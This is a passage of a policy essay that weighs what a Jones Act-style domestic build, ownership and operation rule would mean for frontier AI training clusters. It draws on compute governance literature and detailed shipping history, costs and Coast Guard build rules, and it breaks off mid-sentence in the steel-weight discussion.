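# Jones Act-style rules for AI compute: what the shipping precedent predicts for frontier training clusters

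## What a domestic build, ownership and operation rule would mean for AI compute

The Jones Act, Section 27 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, reserves the carriage of cargo between American ports for American ships. Trade between two points in the same country is called cabotage, and many governments reserve it for domestic carriers. To qualify under the Act, a ship must be built in an American yard (the build test), owned by Americans (the ownership test), and sailed under the US flag with an American crew (the operation test). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Domestic Shipping* lists the build and ownership conditions along with a Coast Guard endorsement, and Keyser's *Course-Correcting the Jones Act* includes crewing and operation among the things the Act reserves for Americans. A three-part rule is a law that imposes all three tests.

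The most capable AI models are trained on frontier training clusters, which are large groups of linked accelerators. Accelerators are chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A three-part rule for this computing power, or "compute", would allow such models to be trained only on clusters with buildings and chips from domestic makers, owned by domestic companies, and run by domestic staff under domestic law. Whether the rule would help a government oversee training is a separate question from whether it would help domestic industry.

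No country has passed a rule of this kind for AI, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for one, whether as a "Jones Act for AI" or under another name. The closest use of the shipping law comes from Reason, a libertarian magazine, which cited it in an attack on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Other proposals share parts of such a rule. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes that the US government speed up permits and power for very large clusters in return for security commitments, on the condition that the clusters are on American soil rather than American-owned. *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, from the AI Now Institute, calls for public research institutions to own and operate data centres on federal land, which is a test of public ownership, not nationality.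 *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses oil, not shipping, as its precedent. The comparison with shipping therefore has to be judged by how well the three tests fit a data centre.

### The layers of a training cluster

A cluster needs land and a lot of electricity. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that a single cluster may need as much as 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. Governments in the Middle East have courted AI companies with cheap power and money from their sovereign wealth funds. The cluster's building houses the accelerators, cooling and networks. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) traces the accelerators' supply chain from Nvidia, the American company that leads in chip design, to TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates fabrication, and then to ASML in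 the Netherlands, the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips need. A compute provider runs the accelerators and either rents them out, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do, or keeps them for its own models. The AI developer supplies the data and training code and takes away the trained model. Investors, who may never visit the site, pay for the cluster.

No engineering constraint requires the parties behind a cluster to share a nationality. A hypothetical cluster could stand on Norwegian land beside a Norwegian dam, use chips designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one, run under a French operator, train a model for a British developer and send its returns to a fund in the Gulf. Such mixtures are normal. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found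 that more than two thirds involved a foreign government or company.

### Three levels of sovereignty and three tests

Governments that want control over AI compute tend to speak of "compute sovereignty" without saying which of these layers they mean. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the term into three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that sell the accelerators. When applied to the layers of a cluster, these levels only partly overlap with the Jones Act tests.

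| Layer | Level of compute sovereignty | Nearest Jones Act test |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Where the compute stands | Operation (the part about whose law applies) |
| Building | Where the compute stands | Build |
| Accelerators | Who makes the chips | Build |
| Compute provider | Who owns the provider | Ownership and operation |
| AI developer | None | None |
| Investors | None, unless they control the provider | Ownership, if their stake gives them control |

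Location differs from the other requirements because it takes the place of a ship's flag. A ship moves, so it needs a flag to keep it under its country's law, while a data centre falls under the law of the country where it stands.

Chips are a harder case. Hawkins and colleagues classify accelerators by vendor, so they count Nvidia's as American, but a shipping-style build test would go by place of manufacture and count most of them as Taiwanese. Their census covered nine large public cloud providers, about 70 percent of the world market, and according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* it found 132 cloud regions (clusters of neighbouring data centres) with AI accelerators, spread over 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their own territory controlled by domestically owned providers. Under a strict test of where the chips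 were made, even the United States would largely fail, since Taiwan produced the great majority of them. The census is only a rough guide to frontier training because it leaves out smaller local providers, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, and clusters that companies build for themselves.

The gap in the table for the AI developer is more serious for oversight. The Jones Act regulates the ship regardless of who owns the cargo. *Transportation of merchandise* (2016), in the U.S. Code, defines merchandise to include even goods that the US government owns. In a training cluster, the equivalent of the cargo is the model, which is what a government worries about. A foreign developer could rent time on a cluster that passed all three tests, train a dangerous model there and take it home as a file.

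Shipping also has a natural trigger, a voyage between two ports in the same country, but a training run has no equivalent. A developer in San Francisco can use accelerators in another country over a network without possessing them, an arrangement known as remote access. Whoever drafted a three-part rule would therefore have to choose whether to reserve training on domestic soil, training by domestic companies anywhere, or training of any model later sold in the country. These would be quite different laws, and the shipping precedent doesn't help choose between them.

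Of the three tests, operation may come nearest to what people mean by control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reduces control to the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act within local limits. American vendors now sell "sovereignty" packages that promise something like this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a buyer's dependence on foreign firms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, France supports its own AI companies and cloud capacity but still buys American chips, an approach CSET calls "partial sovereignty". Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer and diversifying suppliers. Neither approach has much in common with a three-part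 rule, under which a cluster that fails one test fails altogether.

### Two kinds of jurisdiction

A state's legal claim on a cluster can rest on where the cluster stands or on whose company runs it. Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what happens on its soil, so a data centre in Ohio falls under US law whoever owns it. Richardson and colleagues, following the standard American restatement of the law, also include conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects in the state's territory. Nationality jurisdiction is a state's authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so Washington can make demands of an American company about a data centre in Frankfurt. Richardson and colleagues call the operator in such a case a "jurisdictional hook".

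Both of the largest AI powers have laws that can work this way. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement obtain warrants for data that US companies hold in any country, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens and companies to assist state intelligence work when directed. The host state and the home state can therefore both claim jurisdiction over the same building, but Richardson and colleagues point out that actual control depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and the agreements between the governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, because every state has it and because states tend to contest foreign attempts to enforce laws on their soil.

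This weakens much of the case for an ownership test. If the cluster is in the country, the government already has the stronger kind of jurisdiction over it, and a foreign owner must obey the same inspectors as a domestic one. Domestic ownership adds protection from other governments, which could otherwise pressure the operator through its head office. This has some value, especially when the other government is an adversary.

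Abroad, the rule could instead reduce US leverage. In Richardson and colleagues' survey, US companies operated 48 percent of the non-US projects by investment value, and each of those projects is a possible source of leverage for Washington. Washington would lose that leverage if other countries responded with three-part rules of their own.

### What a state needs in order to govern a training run

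To govern frontier training, a state has to know that a run is happening and be able to inspect it, set conditions on it and stop it. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft, because anyone with these learned numbers and suitable hardware can run the model.

Information is the easiest of these for a government to get by law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the possible duties on companies into four groups: notice to the government before a frontier run, information about physical and cyber security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits such duties because a big cluster is hard to hide, its owner can shut users out of it, anyone with access can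 measure its output, and very few companies make the chips. None of these properties depends on the owner's nationality. Norway now requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, and that duty is based on running a data centre in Norway.

Officials don't need an ownership rule to enter a building on their own territory and count racks. They can't tell from a physical inspection which data a customer is training on or how the model behaves, and a domestic operator renting out the machines can't normally see that either.

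In mid-2026, American federal policy attached conditions to AI models rather than to the clusters that train them. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes Executive Order 14409, issued in June, which lets developers voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. Even that bill would not let the agency block a release, and it would apply only after training has finished. Neither measure would give the government authority over the training run itself. An ownership test would not supply that authority either, but a government could legislate for it directly.

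The strongest argument for a nationality rule is that it helps prevent theft of model weights. Domestic ownership and staffing would keep weights out of the hands of an operator that answers to a hostile government, but they wouldn't stop attacks over the network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judges that large providers' default security, combined with customers' own investment in security, is probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against expert, well-funded and persistent ones. Foreign intelligence services belong to the second group, and they can attack an American-owned cluster as readily as a foreign-owned one.

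### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues mainly propose that the companies running the accelerators do part of the state's work. Banks already check who their customers are and report suspicious transfers, and airlines verify passengers and turn some away. A compute provider could similarly act as securer of the site, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

Much of this uses information the provider already has. To send out a bill it must know which customer had which machines for how long, and from that it can estimate the size of a training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) builds an audit on the same accounting, with reports twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. The estimate counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation:

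Compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

If 50,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, ran at 40 percent of that peak for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), they would perform roughly 10^26 FLOP. That is the threshold above which Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required developers to report a training run. The order was Heim and colleagues' main example of their idea entering law, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

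Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, since providers already do it, and think providers can probably tell large training runs from other workloads by their patterns of use. Providers can't check which data went into a run, or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas on the chip to prove a fact about a workload without revealing the rest, might change that, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this use.

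A customer could evade the scheme by dividing a run among several providers so that each sees a total below the threshold. Heim and colleagues partly address this by proposing to record the rate of compute use as well as the total. A customer who trains half a model with one provider and then moves to another still needs a very large number of accelerators at once, which the recorded rate would reveal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would add a platform on which providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more guarded, noting that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers, and that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detection by power use.

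Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme only to the few companies able to train frontier models, and data about companies gets much less legal protection than data about individuals. That seems a fair reply for training, but a weaker one for the use of models after release, where there are many customers and each request is small. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), some now regard controlling that use through cloud providers as partly obsolete, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it elsewhere.

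A provider's usefulness as a check on a developer depends on its independence from that developer and hardly at all on its nationality. The two are often close. In 2024 Google was building data centres for its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties with Microsoft and Amazon respectively. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides gain from false reports in such cases, and they suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps rules that keep provider and customer apart. If one American company owned and operated a domestically built cluster and trained its own models there, the cluster would pass every Jones Act test, but nobody inside it would have a reason to report a violation. A three-part rule might make this arrangement more common by reducing the number of providers a developer could choose from.

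Heim and colleagues also expect that if one country acted alone, providers and customers would move to places with looser rules, which remote access makes easy. They propose a club of countries that would get access to advanced chips only if they adopted the same oversight. The club works only while other countries want to buy foreign chips, and if enough of them copied a build test, they would be committed to making their own instead.

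## The Jones Act from 1920 to 2025: what it requires and what it did to shipping

The Jones Act has required American coastal shipping to use US-built ships for more than a century, long enough to show what such a rule does once domestic makers fall behind foreign ones. Congress wanted the Act to provide a merchant fleet for war and a shipping industry in peacetime. The ocean-going part of that fleet is now about a fifth of its 1950 size, though the Act is only one of several causes.

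### Which voyages the Act covers

The Act's core provision is now Section 55102 of Title 46 of the US Code. It forbids a vessel to provide "any part of the transportation of merchandise by water" between two American points unless American citizens own the vessel and it has a coastwise endorsement, which is a licence for domestic trade. To get one, the owner must show the Coast Guard that the ship passes the build, ownership and operation tests. A company passes the ownership test if Americans hold at least 75 percent of its stock. To pass the operation test, the ship must fly the US flag, and its master, all its officers and at least 75 percent of the remaining crew must be US citizens. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service sets out these thresholds in its 2019 study *Shipping Under the Jones Act*.

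Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides which voyages the Act covers. The Act applies to cargo shipped to Hawaii, Alaska and Puerto Rico, but not to the US Virgin Islands, American Samoa or the Northern Mariana Islands. Ships on the Guam route must have American owners and crews but may be foreign-built. The Act does not cover international trade, and foreign-flag ships carry almost all of that trade.

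Much of the Jones Act's wording exists to stop detours. In 1891 a New York shipper sent 250 kegs of nails to Los Angeles by way of Antwerp on two foreign ships, apparently because this cost less than a direct voyage on an American ship. A court found this legal, so in 1893 and 1898 Congress extended the law to cargo that travels through a foreign port. Shippers in the Alaska trade then moved goods to Vancouver by rail and onward by foreign ship. Senator Wesley Jones of Washington state, whose constituents in Seattle were losing that traffic, closed this route too. His 1920 Act covers transport "by land and water" and refers to American "points" where the old law used "ports".

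Foreign ships may still carry cargo from one U.S. port to another if it becomes a new and different product in a foreign port along the way. A Texas producer, for example, has sent gasoline to the Bahamas for blending and then on to New York. Remote access would give AI developers a similar way around a compute rule that covered only domestic sites. Because data costs almost nothing to move, developers would get around such a rule far more than shippers got around the coastal laws of the 1890s.

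The government may seize cargo shipped in violation of the Jones Act. Alternatively, according to PolicyRisk, a website that republishes and summarises federal law, it may recover the cargo's value or the actual cost of transport, whichever is greater, from anyone who carried the cargo or caused the voyage. This makes the customer liable as well as the carrier. The executive branch can waive the Act in the interest of national defence, as it did after several hurricanes and again in 2026 during the war with Iran, but CBP says commercial convenience isn't a good enough reason.

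### Older coastwise laws and the two aims

The 1920 Act restated an old rule. Winston & Strawn's *Is the Jones Act Really 106 Years Old?* traces it to an English statute of 1563 that reserved coastal trade for English vessels, and to the Navigation Act of 1660. In 1789, the First Congress limited American registration to American-built ships. An 1817 law, worded similarly to the 1563 statute, barred foreign-owned ships from carrying cargo between American ports.

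A build requirement cost little at that time, because the United States had plenty of large timber and built wooden ships cheaply. It lost this advantage in the second half of the nineteenth century, when iron steamships replaced wooden ships and the best yards were in Scotland and England. Congress responded in 1912 by letting foreign-built ships sail under the US flag in international trade, but it kept the build requirement for domestic trade.

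Congress suspended the coastwise laws during the First World War and restored them in 1920. When the war began in 1914, European countries took their merchant ships for the war effort or kept them in harbour for fear of submarines. American exporters depended on foreign ships and had too few to carry their goods. The Act's statement of policy therefore calls for a privately owned fleet that can carry most of the country's trade and support the armed forces in a war or other emergency. In 1970 Congress added efficient yards for building and repair to these goals.

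In 1919 dissenting members of the House committee that handled the bill doubted that a build test would serve these aims. They warned that if American merchants could buy only from American builders, every ship built in the country would "command a higher price than any foreign-built ship". They also thought American shipbuilders would learn to compete if they had to.

### The fleet and the yards

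The dissenters were right about the price of American ships. According to the Congressional Research Service, ships built in American yards cost about 20 percent more than foreign ones in 1922, 50 percent more in the 1930s, twice as much in the 1950s and three times as much by the 1990s. By 2019 an American tanker cost about four times as much as a foreign one, and a container ship five times as much on one consultancy's estimate. The ratio may be higher now. *Washington's Misplaced Shipbuilding Obsession*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the Act, gives a projected cost of $334.5 million each for three container ships under construction in an American yard, against a reported $55 million in China, a ratio of about six. American-flag ships also cost over $6 million a year more to operate than foreign ones, mainly because of crew wages.

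The number of ocean-going ships that qualify under the Act fell from 434 in 1950 to 99 in March 2018. The 2018 ships were much larger, but their combined capacity was still below the 1950 fleet's. The Maritime Administration's *United States Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2025) counted 93 qualifying ships among the 190 ocean-going ships under the US flag in September 2025, and the next year's edition counted 92. These lists leave out the seagoing barges that carriers have adopted because they are cheaper to build and crew. In 2019 these barges carried more coastal cargo than the ships did, although they are slower and handle heavy seas less well.

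Shipbuilding declined too. American yards delivered 15 to 25 large ships a year in the 1970s, about 5 percent of world tonnage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Commercial Shipbuilding in a Global Context* (2023). Deliveries fell to around five a year in the 1980s, and the Service gives the same figure for the current rate. However, its list of yards shows 40 large ocean-going cargo ships between 2010 and 2023, which suggests a rate of just under three a year. At the end of 2022, yards in China had 1,794 large ships on order, compared with 734 in South Korea, 587 in Japan and five in the United States.

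Output this low helps keep prices high. A yard that builds two or three ships a year, sometimes with gaps of several years between container ships, can't spread the cost of designs, tools and trained welders over many hulls. High prices then discourage new orders. Exports might have raised output, but no foreign buyer has bought a large American-built ship in decades. OECD researchers found that American yards sold 91 percent of the 911 vessels they built between 2007 and 2017 to domestic customers, and most of those vessels were small.

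American yards do much better with small craft. They build around 1,000 barges in a typical year, and the Congressional Research Service considers them relatively efficient at this because of the volume. *Commercial Shipbuilding* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report, lists 925 vessels of all kinds for 2024, up from 600 in 2020. The build test has therefore coexisted with a working industry where domestic demand is large enough to support one. For accelerators, the comparable question is how many chips a country's own developers would buy, and only a few countries would buy close to the output of a modern chip factory.

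### What the price gap does to a barrel of fuel

A simplified calculation shows how a dear ship loses cargo. Take a tanker that carries 38,000 tonnes of refined fuel, or about 284,000 barrels. Suppose it costs $47 million from a foreign yard, the Cato Institute's figure for a tanker, and four times as much, $188 million, from an American one. The owner has to recover the price over the life of the ship, with interest. The standard formula for a level annual payment is:

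Annual cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 8 percent over 25 years, the payment is about 9.4 percent of the price, or $4.4 million a year for the foreign ship and $17.6 million for the American one. The American ship therefore costs $13.2 million more a year to finance, and its higher operating costs add another $6 million.

The extra cost per barrel depends on how many voyages the ship makes. The estimate is based on an assumed speed of 14 knots, four days in port per round trip and 350 working days a year. The table's distances from Houston, foreign freight rates and fuel prices are 2018–2019 figures from Kellogg and Sweeney's *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets* (2025).

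| | Houston to New York | Houston to Port Canaveral, Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Distance one way (nautical miles) | 1,915 | 1,129 |
| Voyages a year | 22.7 | 32.6 |
| Extra cost from the build price, per tonne | $15.29 | $10.65 |
| Extra cost from operation, per tonne | $6.95 | $4.84 |
| Total extra cost per tonne | $22.24 | $15.48 |
| Total extra cost per barrel | $2.98 | $2.07 |
| Freight on a foreign ship, per barrel | $1.84 | $1.23 |
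| Freight on a Jones Act ship, per barrel | $4.82 | $3.30 |

The New York result is about 2.6 times the foreign rate, which fits an earlier estimate, cited by Kellogg and Sweeney, that Jones Act freight on this route costs up to three times the foreign rate.

A refiner on the Gulf Coast will ship fuel to the East Coast only if the price there exceeds the Gulf price by more than the cost of freight. In 2018 and 2019 the East Coast price was higher by an average of $2.19 a barrel for gasoline, $2.35 for diesel and $2.84 for jet fuel. Shipping to New York would have been profitable for all three fuels on a foreign tanker at $1.84 a barrel, but not on a new American one at $4.82. Even at an interest rate of 5 percent, freight on the American tanker would be about $4.32. The refiner therefore sends the cargo to Latin America or Europe, and New York buys fuel from across the Atlantic.

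Pipelines and railways gain in the same way. A pipeline to New York would have to charge less than about $14 a tonne to beat foreign ships if they were allowed on the route, but it can charge up to about $36 when it competes only with Jones Act ships. This helps to explain why most Jones Act ships serve Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which no railway or pipeline connects to the contiguous states, and why containers moving between ports within the contiguous states go almost entirely by truck or train.

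Florida has no link to the East Coast pipeline network, and Jones Act tankers supply it, mostly through Tampa and Port Everglades. These ports are closer to Houston than Port Canaveral is, and the calculation suggests that tankers also serve them because some owners have already written off the extra build price. Those owners need only the foreign rate plus the operating gap, about $1.88 a barrel to Port Canaveral, which is below all three price differences. They keep old ships running but have little reason to order new ones.

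The build test accounts for about two thirds of the extra cost. A foreign-built tanker with an American flag and crew could have carried fuel to New York for about $2.77 a barrel, low enough to make shipping jet fuel profitable, but not quite diesel or gasoline. This has some bearing on compute, because wages and the price of capital limit the costs of domestic staffing and ownership, while the cost of a build test depends on how far domestic factories lag behind the best and has no obvious ceiling.

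### Two studies of the effect on trade

Kellogg and Sweeney asked what would have happened to fuel markets in 2018 and 2019 if foreign tankers had been free to sail from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast. Because those voyages were illegal, there were no freight rates to observe, so they estimated them from tanker rates on legal routes from the Gulf to Canada, Mexico, Panama and Rotterdam. They modeled freight as a fixed charge plus a charge for distance, with the total scaled by the state of the tanker market that day. For refined fuel, the distance charge was about 75 cents a barrel per thousand nautical miles.

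They then went through the two years month by month. Whenever the East Coast price exceeded the Gulf price by more than the estimated freight, they redirected Gulf exports to the southern part of the East Coast, up to the amount it had been importing. They sent any remaining exports to the next region north, and so on until the exports ran out or the freight became too expensive. In the model, the East Coast price falls only where Gulf fuel replaces all imports, and the Gulf price rises only if exports stop, because the price depends on where the last barrel comes from or goes to.

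Shipments from the Gulf to the East Coast rose from 253 million to 371 million barrels a year. East Coast prices fell by $0.63 a barrel for gasoline, $0.80 for jet fuel and $0.82 for diesel, while the Gulf price of gasoline rose by $0.30. Consumers gained $769 million a year overall. Producers lost $367 million overall, as East Coast producers, who had been selling at prices that the Act kept high, lost $573 million and Gulf Coast producers gained $205 million. The net gain to consumers and producers together was $403 million a year.

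These amounts are modest for a driver, since $0.63 a barrel is about one and a half cents a gallon. Kellogg and Sweeney note that a widely quoted 2022 estimate of ten cents a gallon exceeds the whole price difference between the two coasts in almost every month from 2015 to 2021. Their model holds production and consumption fixed, so they think it underestimates the long-run effect. It also covers a calm period. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, price differences rose above $15 a barrel, and the right to use any available tanker would have been worth much more.

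Olney's *Cabotage Sabotage?* (2020) covers all goods, using American trade data by commodity, state and mode of transport from 1997 to 2016. Olney compared domestic shipments by water with domestic shipments by other modes and with imports of the same goods, neither of which the Act restricts. States were less likely to receive a good by water from another state than from abroad. When the capacity of the Jones Act fleet fell by 10 percent, domestic water shipments fell by 2.7 percent, and by 6.8 percent in coastal states.

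Falling shipments could also shrink the fleet, since carriers order fewer ships when demand is weak. To rule this out, Olney used shipbuilding in the United Kingdom as a stand-in for foreign competition, because British yards faced the same Asian rivals as American ones but did not depend on American demand for coastal transport. With that correction, a 10 percent fall in the fleet's capacity reduced domestic water trade by 3.4 percent. No comparable data exist from before the Act, so the method measures the effect of a smaller fleet rather than of the law itself. It is still reasonable to attribute the lost trade to the law, because nothing else stops foreign ships from filling the gap.

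Estimates for the whole economy vary much more. The US International Trade Commission put the annual cost at $10 billion in 1991 and $656 million in 2002, and Gourdon and Guilhoto's 2019 estimate for the OECD was $19 billion. The results depend heavily on each model's assumptions about how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. GAO concluded in 2013 that no verifiable estimate was available. The two narrower studies are better evidence of the effect's direction, and Kellogg and Sweeney's is the better guide to its size in one market.

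### Gas carriers

Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships carry at very low temperature in special tanks, is the extreme case. The United States now exports large quantities of it. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found no LNG tankers in the Jones Act fleet and no domestic shipments by sea. Puerto Rico was buying its gas from Trinidad and Tobago while tankers carried LNG from the Gulf Coast to other countries.

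American yards built LNG tankers in the late 1970s, but three later moved to foreign registers. A 1935 law bars ships that leave the American flag from returning to domestic trade. Congress exempted the three tankers in 2011. In 1996 it had also opened the route to Puerto Rico to certain foreign tankers, 37 by one count. By 2019 no owner had used either exemption, and the Service could not say why.

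The Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026) now lists one eligible LNG tanker, the American Energy, which Crowley operates. A French yard built it in 1994, so it qualifies through an exemption from the build test, presumably the one from 1996. No American-built LNG tanker is in the trade.

In this market, the build test therefore protects no American shipbuilder and prevents any shipments beyond what one exempted ship can carry. Without exemptions, a build test for accelerators would have the same effect in any country without a factory that could make them. Developers there would have no legal way to train a frontier model at home, and the government would have no such training to oversee.

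### How much of the decline the Act caused

American yards would have lost most of their market even without the Act. Japan rebuilt its shipyards after the Second World War with standard designs and streamlined production, and by 1956 it led the world in shipbuilding. Its yards became twice as productive as American ones, and South Korea and China later copied its methods. According to Olney, the United States had 64 private yards capable of building large merchant ships after the war and now has a handful. British yards, which had no protected coastal market, also declined.

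The end of subsidies better explains the sudden drop in output in the 1980s. The federal government had been paying American yards part of the cost of new ships so that American owners could buy at the world price. It ended the programme in that decade, and some observers regard this as the main reason output fell from 15 or more ships a year to about five. The build test can't explain the fall because it did not change in those years. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, also points to the Ship Sales Act of 1946, under which the United States supplied 1,113 ships to allied merchant fleets that then competed with its own. Railways and pipelines took domestic cargo from ships too, although expensive ships made that easier.

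The Act made the coastal fleet depend on American shipyards. When those yards became too expensive, coastal carriers could not switch to foreign-built ships, as carriers in a country without a build test can. They had to pay the higher price, keep their old ships or leave the trade.

The Canadian and American fleets on the Great Lakes make a fairly clean comparison. Canada put a 25 percent tariff on imported ships, and while it was in force Canadian owners added no new ships to their lakes fleet, whose youngest vessel dated from 1985. Canada dropped the tariff in 2010, and by 2019 foreign yards had built more than 35 new bulk carriers for the Canadian fleet. On the American side, where the build test still applied, the largest ships were built between 1972 and 1981 and some of the others in the 1940s and 1950s. Demand for lake cargo was weak in both countries, so demand probably doesn't explain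 the difference.

### The defenders' case

The Act's supporters can point to American-flag ships in international trade, which owners have been free to build in any country since 1912. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service found that none of these ships were American-built, despite tax breaks and loan guarantees for owners who chose an American yard. It concluded that the Act's build requirement probably sustains all commercial shipbuilding in the United States. Without it, the country would build fewer than three large cargo ships a year, and perhaps none. GAO also notes that much of the work keeping private yards open comes from owners in domestic trade. In February 2025 there were 145 building yards and more than 300 repair yards, and the Navy relies on such yards for some of its repairs.

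Critics reply that most of these shipyards are too small. In 2021 the Defense Department counted about 25 that could build medium or large vessels. In 2019 the yards that build smaller craft lacked dry docks big enough for the government's reserve cargo ships. Those ships were 44 years old on average, and a shortage of large docks was delaying their repairs.

Trained crews are the more immediate military benefit. The Jones Act fleet employed about 3,380 mariners on ocean-going ships in 2018. They typically spend half the year ashore, and the government counts on those ashore to crew its reserve ships in an emergency. They made up 29 percent of the 11,678 mariners that the Maritime Administration thought necessary to run the reserve and commercial fleets together. The agency judged the total supply of mariners sufficient for the first 180 days of a war but about 1,800 short after that. The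 supply has fallen under the Act, from 25,000 in 1991 to 16,900 in 2004 and to less than half the 1991 figure by 2019. In 2018 the general in charge of military sealift said the country had to "reassess our approach" because the coastal fleet was shrinking.

Defenders also make a security argument that is closer to the concerns about compute. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the Act keeps fuel, food and other critical goods on ships with vetted American crews, under American law. This supports the ownership and operation tests. A foreign-built ship with an American owner, flag and crew would offer the same protection, unless the builder had hidden something in it. That risk is remote for a steel hull but more serious for a chip, whose maker could in principle build in a hidden way to disable it or copy data.

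The Lexington Institute (2026), a think tank that supports the Act, adds that 105 countries have cabotage laws, covering 85 percent of the world's coastline, and that cargo under Jones Act rules "touches 650,000 American jobs". The jobs figure includes work on land and on the tugs, river barges and supply boats that make up most of the domestic fleet. The number of countries shows that reserving coastal trade is common, but it is a weaker defence of the Jones Act in particular, because few of those laws require ships to be built in domestic yards. The OECD's 2018 index ranked American maritime transport as the most restricted among its members, and *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* also argues that protection is common but rarely this strict.

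The armed forces buy foreign ships. In 2019 most of the government's sealift fleet was foreign-built, and the Navy was considering buying more used ships from abroad because new ones from American yards would cost an estimated 26 times as much. A separate programme paid the owners of 60 ships in international trade, most of them foreign-built, about $5 million each per year to keep American crews and be available in wartime. The total, about $300 million a year, is less than the $403 million cost that Kellogg and Sweeney attribute to the Act in fuel markets alone, although the payments do not support shipyards.

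The Congressional Research Service describes an option in which Congress could require the government's own sealift ships to be American-built but let coastal carriers buy ships abroad. Taxpayers would then pay to keep the yards, as they do for other defence assets. Cheaper coastal ships might win cargo back from railways and pipelines and employ more mariners.

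## How "American-built" and "American-owned" are decided in shipping

The South Korean group Hanwha is building the three container ships that the Cato Institute priced at $334.5 million each at its Philadelphia yard. Their fuel tanks come from China and some of their steel from Korea, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hanwha is importing parts for made-in-America ships* (2026). The ships will still legally count as American-built. Congress, the Coast Guard and the courts have given "built" and "owned" narrow technical meanings, and firms in the coastal trade look for the cheapest arrangement that meets those definitions.

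### Hull, superstructure and the 1.5 percent limit

Under the Coast Guard regulations in eCFR's *Documentation of Vessels*, a ship is American-built if workers in the United States make every major component of the hull and superstructure and also carry out all of the ship's assembly. The hull is the outer shell and the internal structure below the main deck, which keep the ship afloat and give it strength. The superstructure is the main deck and any structural part above it, and neither the hull nor the superstructure includes the engine.

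The U.S. Coast Guard decides whether foreign components are "major" by their weight. Its naval architects add up the weight of the foreign-made parts of the hull and superstructure and divide the total by the weight of the ship's steel. A ship fails if the share is above 1.5 percent. The agency's *Review Criteria for Steel Weight Components* (2013, last revised in 2021) lists what counts toward the total.

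| Part of the ship | Does a foreign-made one count towards the 1.5 percent? |
|---|---|
| Hull plating, decks, load-bearing bulkheads | Yes |
| Castings that form part of the hull | Yes |
| Tunnels for the bow thruster | Yes, but not the thruster itself |
| Steel in standard mill sizes that an American yard then cuts and shapes | No |
| Machinery, including modules that a foreign factory has already assembled | No |
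| Foundations that directly support machinery | No |
| Fuel or cargo tanks that are structurally separate from the hull | No |
| Cranes, winches and container racks | No |

The rule on raw steel allows the most foreign material. The U.S. Coast Guard (2012) told the Philadelphia yard that no law or regulation limits the amount of foreign steel in an American-built ship, as long as the steel arrives in the mill's standard shapes and has not been worked abroad. Every plate could come from Korea if workers in the United States cut, bent and welded it.

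A ruling for Matson, the Honolulu shipping line that ordered the three new ships, shows how the sum works. Matson was buying two earlier ships of the same class from the yard, and its lawyer sent the Coast Guard a list of foreign hull parts that weighed 177.8 tonnes. The largest was a single block of 98.9 tonnes. The U.S. Coast Guard (2017) struck out 11 tonnes of hawse pipes, the tubes that anchor chains run through, because they are not part of the hull's structure. That left:

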